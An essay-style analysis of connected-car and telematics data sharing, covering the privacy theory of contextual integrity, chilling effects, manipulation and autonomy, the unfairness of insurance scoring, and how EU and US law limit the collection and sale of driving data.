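In September 2026, researchers at Northeastern University, working with the testing organisation Consumer Reports, published a study of where cars send data. *Study of Data Privacy in the Connected Cars* (Walford, 2026) describes their method. They parked 21 vehicles from model years 2022 to 2025, one at a time, in a tent that blocks radio signals, and connected each to a Wi-Fi access point that logged its outgoing traffic. They collected data from parked cars, from cars driven at moderate speed, and from cars they accelerated, braked and swerved hard. They also used every function they could in 30 companion phone apps, and they accepted all the terms and conditions, as most owners would.

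Nearly every carmaker sent driver-related data to outside companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Pinterest, Snap and Yahoo. Some of these companies also supply software that the car needs, so contact with Google, for instance, doesn't prove that Google used the data for advertising.

The apps shared more data than the cars did. Twenty-eight of the 30 apps contacted at least one advertising or analytics company, and seven sent out data that identified the owner or the car. All seven, including four from GM, paired the vehicle identification number with an email address or a location. An advertising company that already has a profile under that email address can add the car to it.

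Carmakers could avoid much of their cars' contact with advertising and analytics companies. GM's Cadillac Lyriq and Chevrolet Blazer were among the cars that contacted the most of these companies, while its Buick Envista contacted none.

Most of the traffic was encrypted, so the study is better evidence of where data went than of what they contained. It would probably have missed the sales to LexisNexis and Verisk, because GM cars send their data to GM, and GM sends data to brokers from its own computers. The study therefore gives a minimum for how widely driving data travel.

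### One braking record, four recipients

GM and the other defendants have argued that driving on public roads produces public data, according to the headline of Capriel (2025), *Public Roads, Public Data, Cos. Say Of Drivers' Privacy Claims*. Anyone on the pavement can indeed watch a car brake. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, largely to explain why people can still have a complaint about information they have exposed in public.

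On her account, privacy means that information flows in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from, not that it is secret or even that people control it. Patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer, and doctors may pass them to a specialist but not to a newspaper. A full description of a flow includes the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence, by consent or under a court order. If a new practice changes any of these in a way that breaks the setting's norms, there is a presumption against it unless its defenders can show that the new flow serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did.

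Suppose a GM car records that its driver braked hard outside a cancer clinic at 4:52 on a Tuesday afternoon. Every row of the table has the same sender, driver and information. The last column gives the terms in Napa Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), which put California's settlement into effect.

| Recipient | Purpose | Terms for GM in California |
|---|---|---|
| GM's engineers | find out whether a brake part is failing | no consent needed |
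| An insurer | set her premium | consent needed, and state law bars this use anyway |
| The police | investigate a crash at that spot | no consent needed if the request is lawful |
| An advertiser | choose which advertisements she sees | consent needed |

Sending the data to the engineers fits the setting best, because people who buy a car expect its maker to look for faults, and a recall may save their lives. But the engineers have little need for the driver's name. Under the judgment, GM may share such data with outside firms for research only after removing what identifies her.

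Whether telematics invades a driver's privacy depends on the terms under which she shared her data. If she chose a telematics policy, her insurer already receives her hard stops, and she knows why. If the same insurer gets the same record through LexisNexis, the flow breaks the norms even if the insurer uses the record in the same way, because she agreed only to coaching and emergency help.

Most people would accept that the police may ask for the record after a fatal crash. Gigerenzer imagines a box that reports every offence automatically, which would mean constantly sending data about everyone instead of answering a request about one event. The judgment leaves some room for this, since it allows GM to answer "lawful governmental requests" without requiring a judge to approve them.

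The advertiser has the weakest claim to the driver's data. A garage might usefully offer her new brake pads, but the address of the clinic she visits is worth more to a company selling wigs or life insurance, and she can drive without any such company having it.

California's privacy law includes a test much like Nissenbaum's. A company may use data for a new purpose only if it has disclosed that purpose and the purpose is compatible with the context in which it collected the data. The state's regulations give the example of a cloud storage service using its customers' files to develop unrelated facial recognition, which is probably incompatible. California argued that rating drivers for insurers was just as unrelated to calling an ambulance for them, but GM settled, so no court ruled on the point.

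Critics of contextual integrity often object that norms follow practice. If every carmaker sold driving data for twenty years, buyers would come to expect it, and the sales might seem acceptable under the theory. Nissenbaum answers that people can also judge an established norm by the purposes of the setting. That helps less when they disagree about the purposes. California bans insurers from using driving data to set premiums, while other states allow it. These rules reflect different views of whether car insurance should charge each driver for her own risk, and contextual integrity can't settle that disagreement by itself.

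### What a location trace reveals

Where a car is parked most nights shows where its driver lives, and where it is parked on weekdays shows where she works. Visits to the same clinic every third week suggest chemotherapy, regular stops near a mosque on Friday afternoons suggest a religion, and two cars that often spend the night at one address suggest a relationship. California says in its complaint that the parking data LexisNexis bought could show trips to private homes, clinics, houses of worship and protests.

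Guesses based on where someone parks can be wrong. A man who parks outside a clinic every third week may be there to service its boiler. An insurer or jealous spouse who mistakes him for a patient could harm him as much as they could harm a real patient. *On the Road to Risk*, by the American privacy group EPIC, warns that connected cars bring greater risks for targets of domestic violence. An abusive partner who controls the car's app may be able to see where the victim has gone without buying data from a broker.

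Taking names off the data gives only modest protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. The records gave only the hour and the nearest phone mast, but four points chosen at random from a person's records were enough to single out 95% of people. To attach a name, somebody would still have to know four places where the person had been and when, but a colleague or neighbour often does. Driving data with a position every three seconds is far more detailed than these phone records.

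In 2014 the data scientist Anthony Tockar used records of New York taxi trips, which the city had released without passengers' names, to map where late-night passengers from a strip club got out. Some drop-offs clustered at a few houses, and with other information online he worked out who one regular visitor probably was.

A driving log that contains no locations can still reveal where someone went. *Elastic Pathing* (Rutgers University, 2014) estimated destinations from only a car's speed readings and the trip's starting point, which an insurer usually knows because it is the customer's home. The software matched stops and slow turns to a street map, and came within 500 metres of the destination for between a fifth and a quarter of trips. This is unreliable for tracking someone on a single day, but people repeat their journeys, so several weeks of estimates could identify the right place.

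### People who never agreed

Dahl's report included his wife's trips as well as his own. Even if he had knowingly signed up for the scheme, she would have had no say. The same is true of a teenager who borrows the family car, or a friend whose house the driver visits every Thursday.

Data about some people can also reveal facts about others. In a project published in 2009, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted men's sexual orientation from the Facebook friends who had stated theirs. They tested the method on ten men they knew were gay but whose profiles didn't say so, and it identified all ten. The test was tiny, and they couldn't check how many straight men the method would have flagged.

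In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) studied far more people and measured how well anyone could predict a Twitter user's next words. They used the same kind of entropy calculation that Song and colleagues applied to phone locations. The posts of eight or nine of a user's contacts contained about 95% of the predictive information available from those posts and the user's own combined. Leaving Twitter would therefore do little to make someone unpredictable if her friends stayed. The study covered words, but the same may be true of journeys, since friends and couples also travel together.

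Insurance has a simpler version of this problem. Suppose four drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. It can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $700. It then offers to monitor drivers and charge those who accept their true cost. The $400 and $600 drivers accept. The other two cost $900 on average, so the insurer raises their price to that, and the $800 driver accepts monitoring to save $100. The last driver has revealed nothing, but the insurer now knows he costs $1,000 and charges him that.

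Economists call this unravelling. In the example it benefits careful drivers at the expense of a dangerous one, which many people would think fair. Unravelling would also raise the price for a careful driver who refused monitoring because she didn't want her trips to a refuge recorded. It had not gone far at the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied, where most new customers did not complete the monitoring programme.

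### When surveillance changes behaviour

The sales to brokers gave GM's customers no incentive to drive better until they learned that their hard stops were being reported to insurers, though Smart Driver's own feedback may have improved some people's driving. Dahl's higher premium penalised him for recorded behaviour without telling him what to change. By contrast, a driver who believes that an empty camera housing contains a camera will slow down for it. Surveillance affects behaviour through what people believe about it, especially whether they think the record could be used against them.

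An operator that wants to steer people must therefore let them know it is watching. One that only wants to predict them may do better in secret, because people can't adjust their behaviour to suit a measure they haven't heard of. GM's sales of driving data are good evidence for part of premise 4, that companies have a motive to collect behavioural data, but poor evidence that anyone wanted to make drivers behave more regularly.

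People who know about surveillance may also give up legal activities, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The traditional explanation is that they fear punishment and aren't sure what the law forbids. The legal scholar Jon Penney, in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), finds this too narrow, because people also hold back when no law threatens them. He argues that when people feel watched and aren't sure what is acceptable, they follow what they think others do and approve of. On this theory, surveillance makes people conform as well as hold back. That is close to premise 3, since someone who acts like everyone else is easier to predict from other people's records.

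Penney tested for this self-censorship in an earlier study, *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency collected. Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20% after the leaks.

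The drop suggests that fear of surveillance deterred people from legal, harmless reading, but 32 months of data are too few to rule out coincidence. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. Page views also don't show who stopped reading.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar result in different data in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and asked people to rate how much trouble each term might cause them. After the leaks, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. A general change in search habits is a less likely explanation because the study also compared these terms with less sensitive ones. Together, the two studies are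 good evidence that news of surveillance discouraged some lawful reading, at least for a time.

There is less evidence about streets. The Associated Press reported in 2012 that New York's police had recorded the number plates of cars parked near mosques. For *Mapping Muslims* (2013), civil rights groups interviewed 57 American Muslims about police surveillance in the city, and many described avoiding mosques or political conversation. The interviewees were not a random sample, and nobody counted mosque attendance before and after the surveillance began. Still, they described people avoiding places, which is the behavior a network of plate readers would be most likely to cause.

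The longest-lasting effects come from a far harsher system, the East German secret police, or Stasi. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties where the Stasi had, for administrative reasons, used different numbers of informers. Counties with more informers had lower trust and lower election turnout after reunification. Everyone knew that informers existed, but not who they were. The Stasi also ruined careers and imprisoned people, so the study can't show how much harm came from the surveillance alone.

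None of these studies measured whether people became more alike, so Penney's claim about conformity has less support than his claim about silence. They also suggest that a driving log would mainly discourage people from going to certain places. A driver is unlikely to feel inhibited about braking, but she might hesitate to park outside a clinic or a protest.

### The trade for a discount

Some would reply that many drivers know exactly what they are giving up and think the discount is worth it. In support of this, the monitored customers in Jin and Vasserman's study had knowingly chosen monitoring. People also often give up data for very little. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker offered MIT students a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. Many who said they cared about privacy handed the addresses over, though only the students received anything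 in return.

The reply defends telematics policies reasonably well, but it doesn't fit what GM did. A trade requires each side to know what it is giving and getting. GM's customers got driving tips, and the states say some hadn't accepted the terms themselves. The 370,000 whom the app misinformed could not have agreed to such a trade. GM did offer a programme that could lead to insurance discounts, but it told drivers that the programme would share only anonymous data. According to Oregon's complaint, GM sold identifiable data on everyone in Smart Driver, whether or not they had joined the discount programme.

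GM's sale of driving data seems to have been a bad deal for the average driver, even if perhaps many would have clicked "accept" without reading the terms, which is GM's best counterargument. Jin and Vasserman estimated that customers of the insurer they studied disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, while GM earned about $2 per driver. The $93 comes from another company's customers and probably includes the nuisance of fitting a device. But even if GM's customers minded only a tenth as much, GM's earnings from the sale would not have been enough to compensate them.

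The California judgment requires GM to ask separately for each unrelated service that uses driving data, which would make a real trade of data for services more likely. A driver can then accept crash assistance and refuse to share her braking data with an insurer. But GM has to ask only its OnStar customer, even though the log will also include the driving of everyone else who uses the car.

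## Autonomy, and who is made predictable for whom

A driver who has agreed to every use of her data can still object to what an operator does to her behaviour. The usual objection is that the operator has reduced her autonomy. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats autonomy as the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. Its test is whether a person could, when asked why she acted, give reasons that she recognises and endorses.

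A person need not have thought about her reasons at the time. A man who has driven the same way to work for ten years passes the test if he can say that it's quick and he likes the river. He also passes if his father taught him the route, since everyone's reasons come partly from other people. Autonomy in this sense covers much more than the moral choices that a speed limiter removes.

### Ways to change what someone does

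Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She could persuade them by pointing out that shoppers stay out later then, so the staff would earn more commission. She could also offer overtime pay. Susser and colleagues count open incentives like this as a form of persuasion, provided people can reasonably turn them down. Threatening to sack anyone who goes home would be coercion, because it would leave the staff only one acceptable option.

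Unlike coercion, manipulation is hidden. Suppose the manager finds out which of her staff feel guilty easily and arranges for them to overhear that the team is struggling. They stay late without knowing that she planned it, so they couldn't explain exactly why they stayed, as coerced staff could. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as covertly subverting someone's decision-making, typically by exploiting a weakness.

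*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) examines nudges, which software has made more powerful. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging its customers. A telematics discount is not a nudge, because it changes what driving costs.

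Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including an ambulance on its way to an emergency. Google Maps tracks each car and the traffic around it, and if a driver ignores a turn, it suggests a new route from the car's current position. Yeung calls nudges that continuously adjust to the person "hypernudges". She worries about their reach as well as their precision, since a hump affects a car or two at a time while a platform can influence millions of people at once.

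Neither feature makes Google Maps manipulative. The driver chose the destination, knows that the app is directing her and can say why she turned left. She would have a complaint if the app took her past a restaurant that had secretly paid for the detour, since she would wrongly think the app had chosen that route because it was quickest.

### Three offers to a driver

Suppose a woman reads an insurer's published scoring rules, finds them reasonable and signs up for a 10% discount. She starts to brake earlier. If a friend asks why, she can say it saves her money and is probably safer. The insurer has changed her behaviour, and may have made it more regular, without reducing her autonomy. If it kept some thresholds secret, she would know less about what she was responding to, but would still know it was scoring her.

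A hidden prompt is harder to defend. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app sometimes told them they were just short of an earnings target, for example $10 away from $330. The target was arbitrary, and the message exploited people's reluctance to stop just before reaching a goal. A company could also use a driver's voice to detect when he felt low, and send the message only then. This is plausible, given that in 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless", though Facebook called the report misleading.

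The driver in this example sees the message but doesn't know why it came at that moment. He thinks he kept working for the extra $10, but the company chose to send the message when he was least able to refuse. That is manipulation, and would be even if the company used his mood to get him to go home and rest. Susser and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. An alarm that sounds when a trucker's eyes close avoids this problem because the trucker knows what it is for.

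The definition works less well for tricks that people recognize. A driver who knows about the earnings targets may still find it hard to log off. According to Susser and colleagues, someone who knowingly gives in to temptation has not been manipulated. But a company that keeps exploiting a known weakness hardly treats its drivers better just because they have noticed the trick.

In the third case, an insurer offers a discount so large that the driver can't afford to refuse it. Whether an option is acceptable depends partly on the person's circumstances, so the same discount may be an incentive for a surgeon but impossible to refuse for an apprentice who has to drive to work. According to *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024), many young drivers in the United Kingdom can afford insurance only if they accept monitoring.

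Whether such an offer is coercive also depends on what the apprentice could have had without it. Suppose she can pay at most £1,500 a year, and an insurer charges £2,000 without monitoring and £1,200 with it. If unmonitored drivers of her age cost £2,000 to insure, the offer lets her drive when she otherwise couldn't. If they cost £1,400 and the insurer raised the price to push them into monitoring, the insurer has taken away an option she could afford. She sees the same prices in both cases, so she can't tell which one she is in unless she sees the insurer's costs. Unravelling can also take away the affordable option without anyone intending it.

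### The claim that predictability is itself a harm

These complaints are about how an operator influences people. Some writers make a broader claim, that people lose something when operators make them predictable, even if nobody tricks or forces them. Their arguments can be combined into one:

- People partly make their own lives, by choosing things that their past did not settle.
- They can do this only if their surroundings leave several futures open and let them dispute how others describe them.
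- Operators that profit from accurate predictions arrange those surroundings so that unlikely futures drop out.
- People therefore lose something important, even if they are content and the predictions are correct.

Zuboff's version of the first step is a "right to the future tense", which *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff* bases on free will and the openness of the future. A woman who says "I will be there on Friday" is making a commitment rather than a forecast, and her commitment helps to make the statement true. A company that steers her there on Friday gets the same result without her commitment.

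Much of Zuboff's complaint, however, is about hidden influence. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, quotes her ironic picture of a "utopia of certainty", in which people cannot resist behaviour modification because they don't notice it. This objection to manipulation doesn't show that a driver loses anything when she openly agrees to become steadier.

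*Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (Hildebrandt, 2019) bears on the second step. Hildebrandt thinks that software can compute anyone's behaviour in several ways, each of which yields a different identity. She does not claim that each person has a small inner core that computers can't reach. A driver who often brakes hard might be aggressive, have a badly designed junction on her commute, or have become nervous after having a baby. People exercise agency partly by moving between such descriptions and resisting some of them. They have less room to do so if every insurer and employer relies on a single computation.

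For Hildebrandt, the harm comes from organisations rearranging a person's surroundings because they believe the computation, whether or not it is accurate. *The AI Human Condition is a Dilemma between Authenticity and Freedom* describes how the networking site LinkedIn sends nurses openings at other hospitals and shields them from jobs in accounting. A nurse who never sees an accounting job is more likely to stay a nurse, which makes the site's profile of her look correct. But the essay also points out that people often become someone else anyway, when they go to college, marry or have children, and that old profiles then fail.

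The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger are more concerned with habits. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2020), they compare people with "simple machines", which are programmed and fully predictable. They fear a world in which such people "perform rather than live their lives". *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off* (Frischmann, 2016) gives the example of online contracts, which it describes as nudging people to behave like machines. Most people have learned to click "I agree" without reading. Frischmann thinks such changes go unnoticed because people weigh the pros and cons of each small step and never consider where the steps lead.

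Frischmann and Selinger use Robert Nozick's experience machine to answer the objection that people seem happy with the results. The machine is an imaginary device that would give its user a lifetime of any experiences she wanted. They say most people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that people value more than how their lives feel from the inside.

The evidence for lasting changes in habit is weaker. Clicking "I agree" may be a sensible response to contracts that nobody has time to read, and it doesn't show that people have stopped thinking about other decisions. The drivers Jin and Vasserman studied went back to making more claims once the insurer removed its device, so months of scoring apparently hadn't turned them into simple machines. That result does support one of Frischmann and Selinger's proposals, a "freedom to be off", since the drivers returned to their old habits only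 because the monitoring ended, though their return was bad for road safety.

The last step of the argument fails as it stands. A woman's colleagues may be sure that she would never take a bribe, but only because she has firm reasons of her own. Their confidence does her no harm. Any harm must come from how someone makes a person predictable or from how the prediction is used.

### Promises, manners and lane markings

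Social life also depends on people being predictable, so predictability is not in itself a harm. A father who promises to collect his daughter at three makes himself more predictable, and she can play happily until then because of it. With good manners, strangers know roughly what to expect from each other. Lane markings greatly restrict where people drive, and they allow thousands of drivers to pass within a few feet of one another at speed. Without such regularities, people could plan very little, so they would have less autonomy.

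Critics of engineered predictability recognise that shared rules and expectations can be useful. Hildebrandt writes that contracts create the expectations on which daily life depends, and that a basketball player must know the rules to see what she can do next. Frischmann and Selinger say that trust and rules let human societies grow beyond groups of about 150. In an interview that Stanford CIS reprinted, Frischmann says that civilisations have re-engineered humanity for millennia. These critics therefore need some way to distinguish useful rules, such as lane markings, from the influences they object to, such as hidden prompts.

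Three features seem to matter: mutuality, meaning that each side can predict the other; a shared purpose; and freedom to leave the arrangement or help revise it.

| Arrangement | Who can predict whom | Whose purpose it serves | Leaving or revising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings | all drivers, each other | everyone who wants to arrive safely | residents can press the city to change them |
| A promise to collect a child | the child relies on her father, and he knows where she will be | both | he can phone and ask to change the time |
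| A published driving score | the insurer predicts her claims, and she can predict her score | partly shared, since both want fewer crashes | she can leave if she can afford another policy |
| A prompt timed to a driver's mood | the company predicts the driver | mainly the company's | he can't object to something he doesn't know about |

An arrangement that makes people predictable can be justified even if it lacks mutuality, a shared purpose or a way out. A judge can order a speed limiter for a dangerous driver without his agreement, and the driver can't remove it when he likes, because he might otherwise kill someone. An operator that wants to make people predictable without these features needs a reason of that kind, and cheaper or more accurate predictions are not enough.

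### Who gets the certainty

Operators leave out mutuality more often than anything else. Hong (2020), in *The Moralisation of Predictivity in the Age of Data-Driven Surveillance*, describes growing pressure on people to live in more predictable and machine-readable ways, and to adapt to the flaws of the systems that watch them. Hong's later paper, *Prediction as Extraction of Discretion*, adds that making people more predictable for managers or police often makes life less predictable for the people being managed or policed.

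This can happen at work. Uber wants enough drivers on the road to serve passengers quickly and cheaply, while drivers prefer shortages, because fares surge when drivers are scarce. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber encouraged drivers towards busy areas with maps in its app that mixed current and predicted demand. Uber got a steadier supply of drivers, but a driver who followed the map might arrive after the higher fares had gone. Truckers have a similar problem with the electronic log. A dispatcher can use it to see exactly how many hours a driver has left, but the driver can't use it to see how long he will have to wait at the next warehouse.

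Employers can sometimes give workers more certainty without losing their own. In a randomised trial at Gap clothing stores, published in 2018, managers gave staff more regular shifts, and sales rose by about 7%. Many shops still set hours at short notice so that staffing matches the latest sales forecast. A worker who has to keep her week free in case a manager needs her is dependable to the shop, but she can't easily arrange childcare or a second job.

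Policing can have harsher effects. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used police records to list people it thought likely to offend. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that deputies repeatedly visited their homes, sometimes late at night, and wrote tickets for overgrown grass and missing mailbox numbers. People on the list could not know when deputies would next come or why. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) reports that in some places less than 1% of policing software's predictions were accurate, and that in others the software disproportionately pointed to Black neighbourhoods.

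Hong also describes a case in which the authorities helped to produce the behaviour they were looking for. Undercover FBI agents and informants supplied a suspect, Sami Osmakac, with fake weapons, the money to buy them and training in how to use them, until he had done enough to justify an arrest. This resembles the fictitious platform that made its risk scores come true by sending notifications to its riskiest drivers. The operation couldn't show what Osmakac would have done if the FBI had left him alone, although a jury convicted him and the FBI could argue that a harmless man would have walked away.

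Hong's claim is about what often happens, and there are clear exceptions. People under surveillance gain certainty when the operator also has to follow a published rule. A speed camera with a posted limit and a fixed fine makes drivers behave more regularly, but it also makes enforcement more predictable for them than when an officer can stop whomever he likes. Hong worries that surveillance leaves less room for human discretion, but for Black drivers, whom some officers stop more readily, less discretion may mean a more predictable journey.

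### The night nurse and the careful teenager

Gigerenzer's example of hospital staff shows how a published rule can still be unfair. If night driving counts for a fifth of the score, a nurse who works only nights may get no more than 80 out of 100, however well she drives. She can't avoid the penalty without changing her job or her shifts, so it does little to change her behaviour and mostly just raises her insurance premium. A manager who changes her rota at short notice in effect changes her premium too.

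Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest four signs that an insurer's pricing may be unfair: customers can't influence the premium, it depends on something that seems irrelevant to them, it increases financial inequality, or it excludes people from insurance. They think behaviour-based insurance usually avoids the first two problems, because people control how they drive and can see why it matters. By contrast, some Dutch insurers charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 11B.

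The nurse's case shows that people can't always control their behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the tariff uses irrelevant factors, since driving at night is riskier and most people can see why. But part of the extra risk comes from people who have been drinking. A sober nurse driving home pays for some of their crashes, so the tariff has moved her from one group average to another.

Whether the nurse should pay more also depends on what insurance is for. Under what insurers call actuarial fairness, each customer's premium should match her own risk, so the nurse should pay for whatever extra risk driving at night actually adds. Under "subsidising solidarity", customers agree to share some of each other's costs. Patients need nurses at three in the morning, which is a good reason for other drivers to share the cost of that extra risk. An insurer could spread the cost by dropping night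 driving from the score while still counting speeding and phone use, which the nurse can control.

The effect on inequality is harder to judge. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that people in badly paid jobs may work more night shifts, drive home tired and get worse driving scores. They add that overworked partners in law firms may be just as tired, so the effect could go either way. They are more confident that richer people can afford to refuse monitoring. An £800 discount will persuade an apprentice to share journey data much more easily than it will persuade a lawyer.

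The best argument for behaviour-based premiums is that they help careful young drivers. Suppose an insurer covers ten nineteen-year-olds. Eight are careful and cost £800 a year each, while two are reckless and cost £4,800 each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone the average, £1,600, so the careful drivers pay twice what they cost. Monitoring lets it charge them £800. A careful teenager who couldn't afford £1,600 can now drive to college or a job, which gives her more choices about her own life than she had when she was charged the group's average. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, also says that telematics can bring some young drivers affordable cover for the first time.

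The two reckless drivers now face a premium of £4,800, which may keep them off the road. That is a form of exclusion, but they can lower the price by driving better, and other people are safer in the meantime. Excluding them would be much harder to justify if one of them were a careful night nurse whose premium the formula had set too high.

The careful teenager still has less choice about monitoring than an older driver whose insurer offers an affordable price without it. Her insurer could narrow this gap by monitoring her only until it knows how she drives, as the insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study did. She would still have to share months of driving data to show that she is more careful than most teenagers.

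## How law limits monitoring and sanctions

The law applies when an insurer collects driving data, draws inferences from them, passes them on, or bases a sanction on them. It applies at the same stages when a city uses cameras.

### Collecting data

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered almost every organisation in the European Union that handles information about identifiable people. A parallel directive covers the police. A company needs a legal basis for collecting data, such as consent or a contract. It must also state its purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data once it no longer needs them. A telematics insurer can meet these conditions fairly easily, because the customer has bought a policy that depends on recording her driving. The insurer would find it harder to justify logging her position every three seconds if its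 pricing formula used only speed and braking.

People don't sign a contract agreeing to be filmed by street cameras, so police usually need a statute to use them. In March 2019 a court in Hanover ordered the police to switch off Germany's first average-speed cameras because they photographed every passing number plate, and no law allowed the police to record drivers who had done nothing wrong. Lower Saxony's parliament passed such a law within months, and the cameras came back on. The ruling made politicians vote openly on the monitoring, but it couldn't stop them from approving it.

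The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and most of these require consent before a company uses someone's precise location. In 2025 Oregon extended its law to every carmaker, no matter how few residents' data the company holds. A 2015 federal law gives car owners the data in their cars' crash recorders, but these cover only the seconds around a crash. *Merkley Relaunches Effort to Protect Driver's Privacy* (Park, 2026) reports that Senator Jeff Merkley reintroduced a broader bill, the Car Privacy Rights Act, in October 2026. EPIC sees progress in the recent state laws and enforcement, but also major gaps.

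Carmakers object that such laws can require changes faster than they can make them. *Tracking Laws Could See Automakers Fully Stop Sales In California* (Clark, 2026) reported their warning that they could not sell cars in the state from 4 July unless it amended a vehicle-tracking law. Engineers settle much of a car's design years before it goes on sale, so the complaint is fair where a rule requires new hardware. This is a reason to phase rules in by model year rather than drop them.

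Since 2016, about two dozen American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require elected representatives to vote before a department acquires surveillance technology. Under a typical ordinance, the police must publish, before the vote, what the equipment does, what it costs, who may see the data and how long they will keep the data. If they acquire the equipment, they must report each year on how they use it. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also barred city departments from using face recognition.

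Police object that the votes delay useful tools. San Francisco's voters partly agreed in March 2024, and the city's police can now try a new technology for up to a year before the board of supervisors votes on a policy for it. A trial can produce good evidence, but by the end the cameras are up and officers rely on them, so the board will find it harder to vote no. The ordinances also don't cover private cameras. A shop or a homeowners' association can install plate readers without a vote and let the police search the records.

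### Drawing inferences

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to review the decision. A €20 rise in an insurance premium is probably too small to count as significant, but a rise that stops an apprentice from driving to work probably counts.

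In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can be making automated decisions even if it only sells scores. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that producing a score can be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when accepting or refusing a customer. In a later case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind their score. European drivers could use both rulings against a broker whose rating largely determined their premium. Neither ruling entitles them to see every feature and its weight, which Gigerenzer and his colleagues want companies to disclose.

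These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its definition of personal data and Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text in which the member states appeared to have dropped both changes. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position the member states agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments there in its *Ranking*. The current GDPR stays in force until the institutions reach a deal.

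The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using AI, such as face recognition software, to identify people at a distance in real time in public places, with three exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lists them as searches for specific victims, the prevention of specific threats such as terrorist attacks, and searches for suspects of specific offences. A country that wants to use an exception must first pass a law allowing it, and police normally need advance permission from a judge or an independent authority.

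Police in the EU therefore couldn't run a screen like Ningbo's, which named jaywalkers as they crossed. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for the Act, explains the ban in *Prohibited practices*. Live identification makes people feel constantly watched, may discourage them from assembling, and leaves little chance to correct a mistake before officers act on it. Police can object that a camera might spot a wanted man in a crowd when no officer would. The exceptions to the ban meet much of that objection for serious crimes, but not for ordinary theft.

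Police can still run face recognition on recorded footage, subject to other rules. The ban doesn't affect plate readers, because number plates aren't biometric data, or cameras that detect a phone in a driver's hand, because they don't identify anyone by face. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them. But the Bundesnetzagentur points out that this ban doesn't cover predictions about places or administrative offences. Most speeding in Germany is an administrative offence, so a German city could try to predict who will speed without breaking this rule.

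### Passing data on

Under the GDPR, a company that collected data for one purpose cannot use it for an incompatible one unless people consent or a specific law allows it. A carmaker that gathered braking data to coach drivers would find it very hard to justify selling the data to insurers. The American orders against GM impose similar limits, but only on GM.

Several American states now restrict such sales more generally. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, since October 2025, and Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026. California residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their data with one request on a state website, and brokers have had to comply since August 2026. The California law exempts reports covered by the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, including those that brokers sell to insurers for pricing.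 A driver like Kenn Dahl can use the federal law to see such a report and dispute its errors, but can't have an accurate record of hard braking deleted.

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given people who own or lease a connected car the right to get the data it generates and have the carmaker send it to a repairer or insurer of their choice. The recipient may use the data only for the purpose the driver has agreed to, and may not profile her unless the service she asked for requires it. The right covers readings such as speed, but not conclusions the carmaker has derived from them, such as a driving score. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to the Data Act are still under negotiation.

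Carmakers worry that sharing data will expose trade secrets and make cars easier to hack, and the Act lets them withhold data in some of these cases. For drivers, the main benefit is competition. A careful driver can take her record to a rival insurer instead of starting again without one. But being able to send a record in a few clicks also makes unravelling easier, and the Act doesn't stop insurers from charging more to people who refuse to share. It also gives no say to someone who borrows the car.

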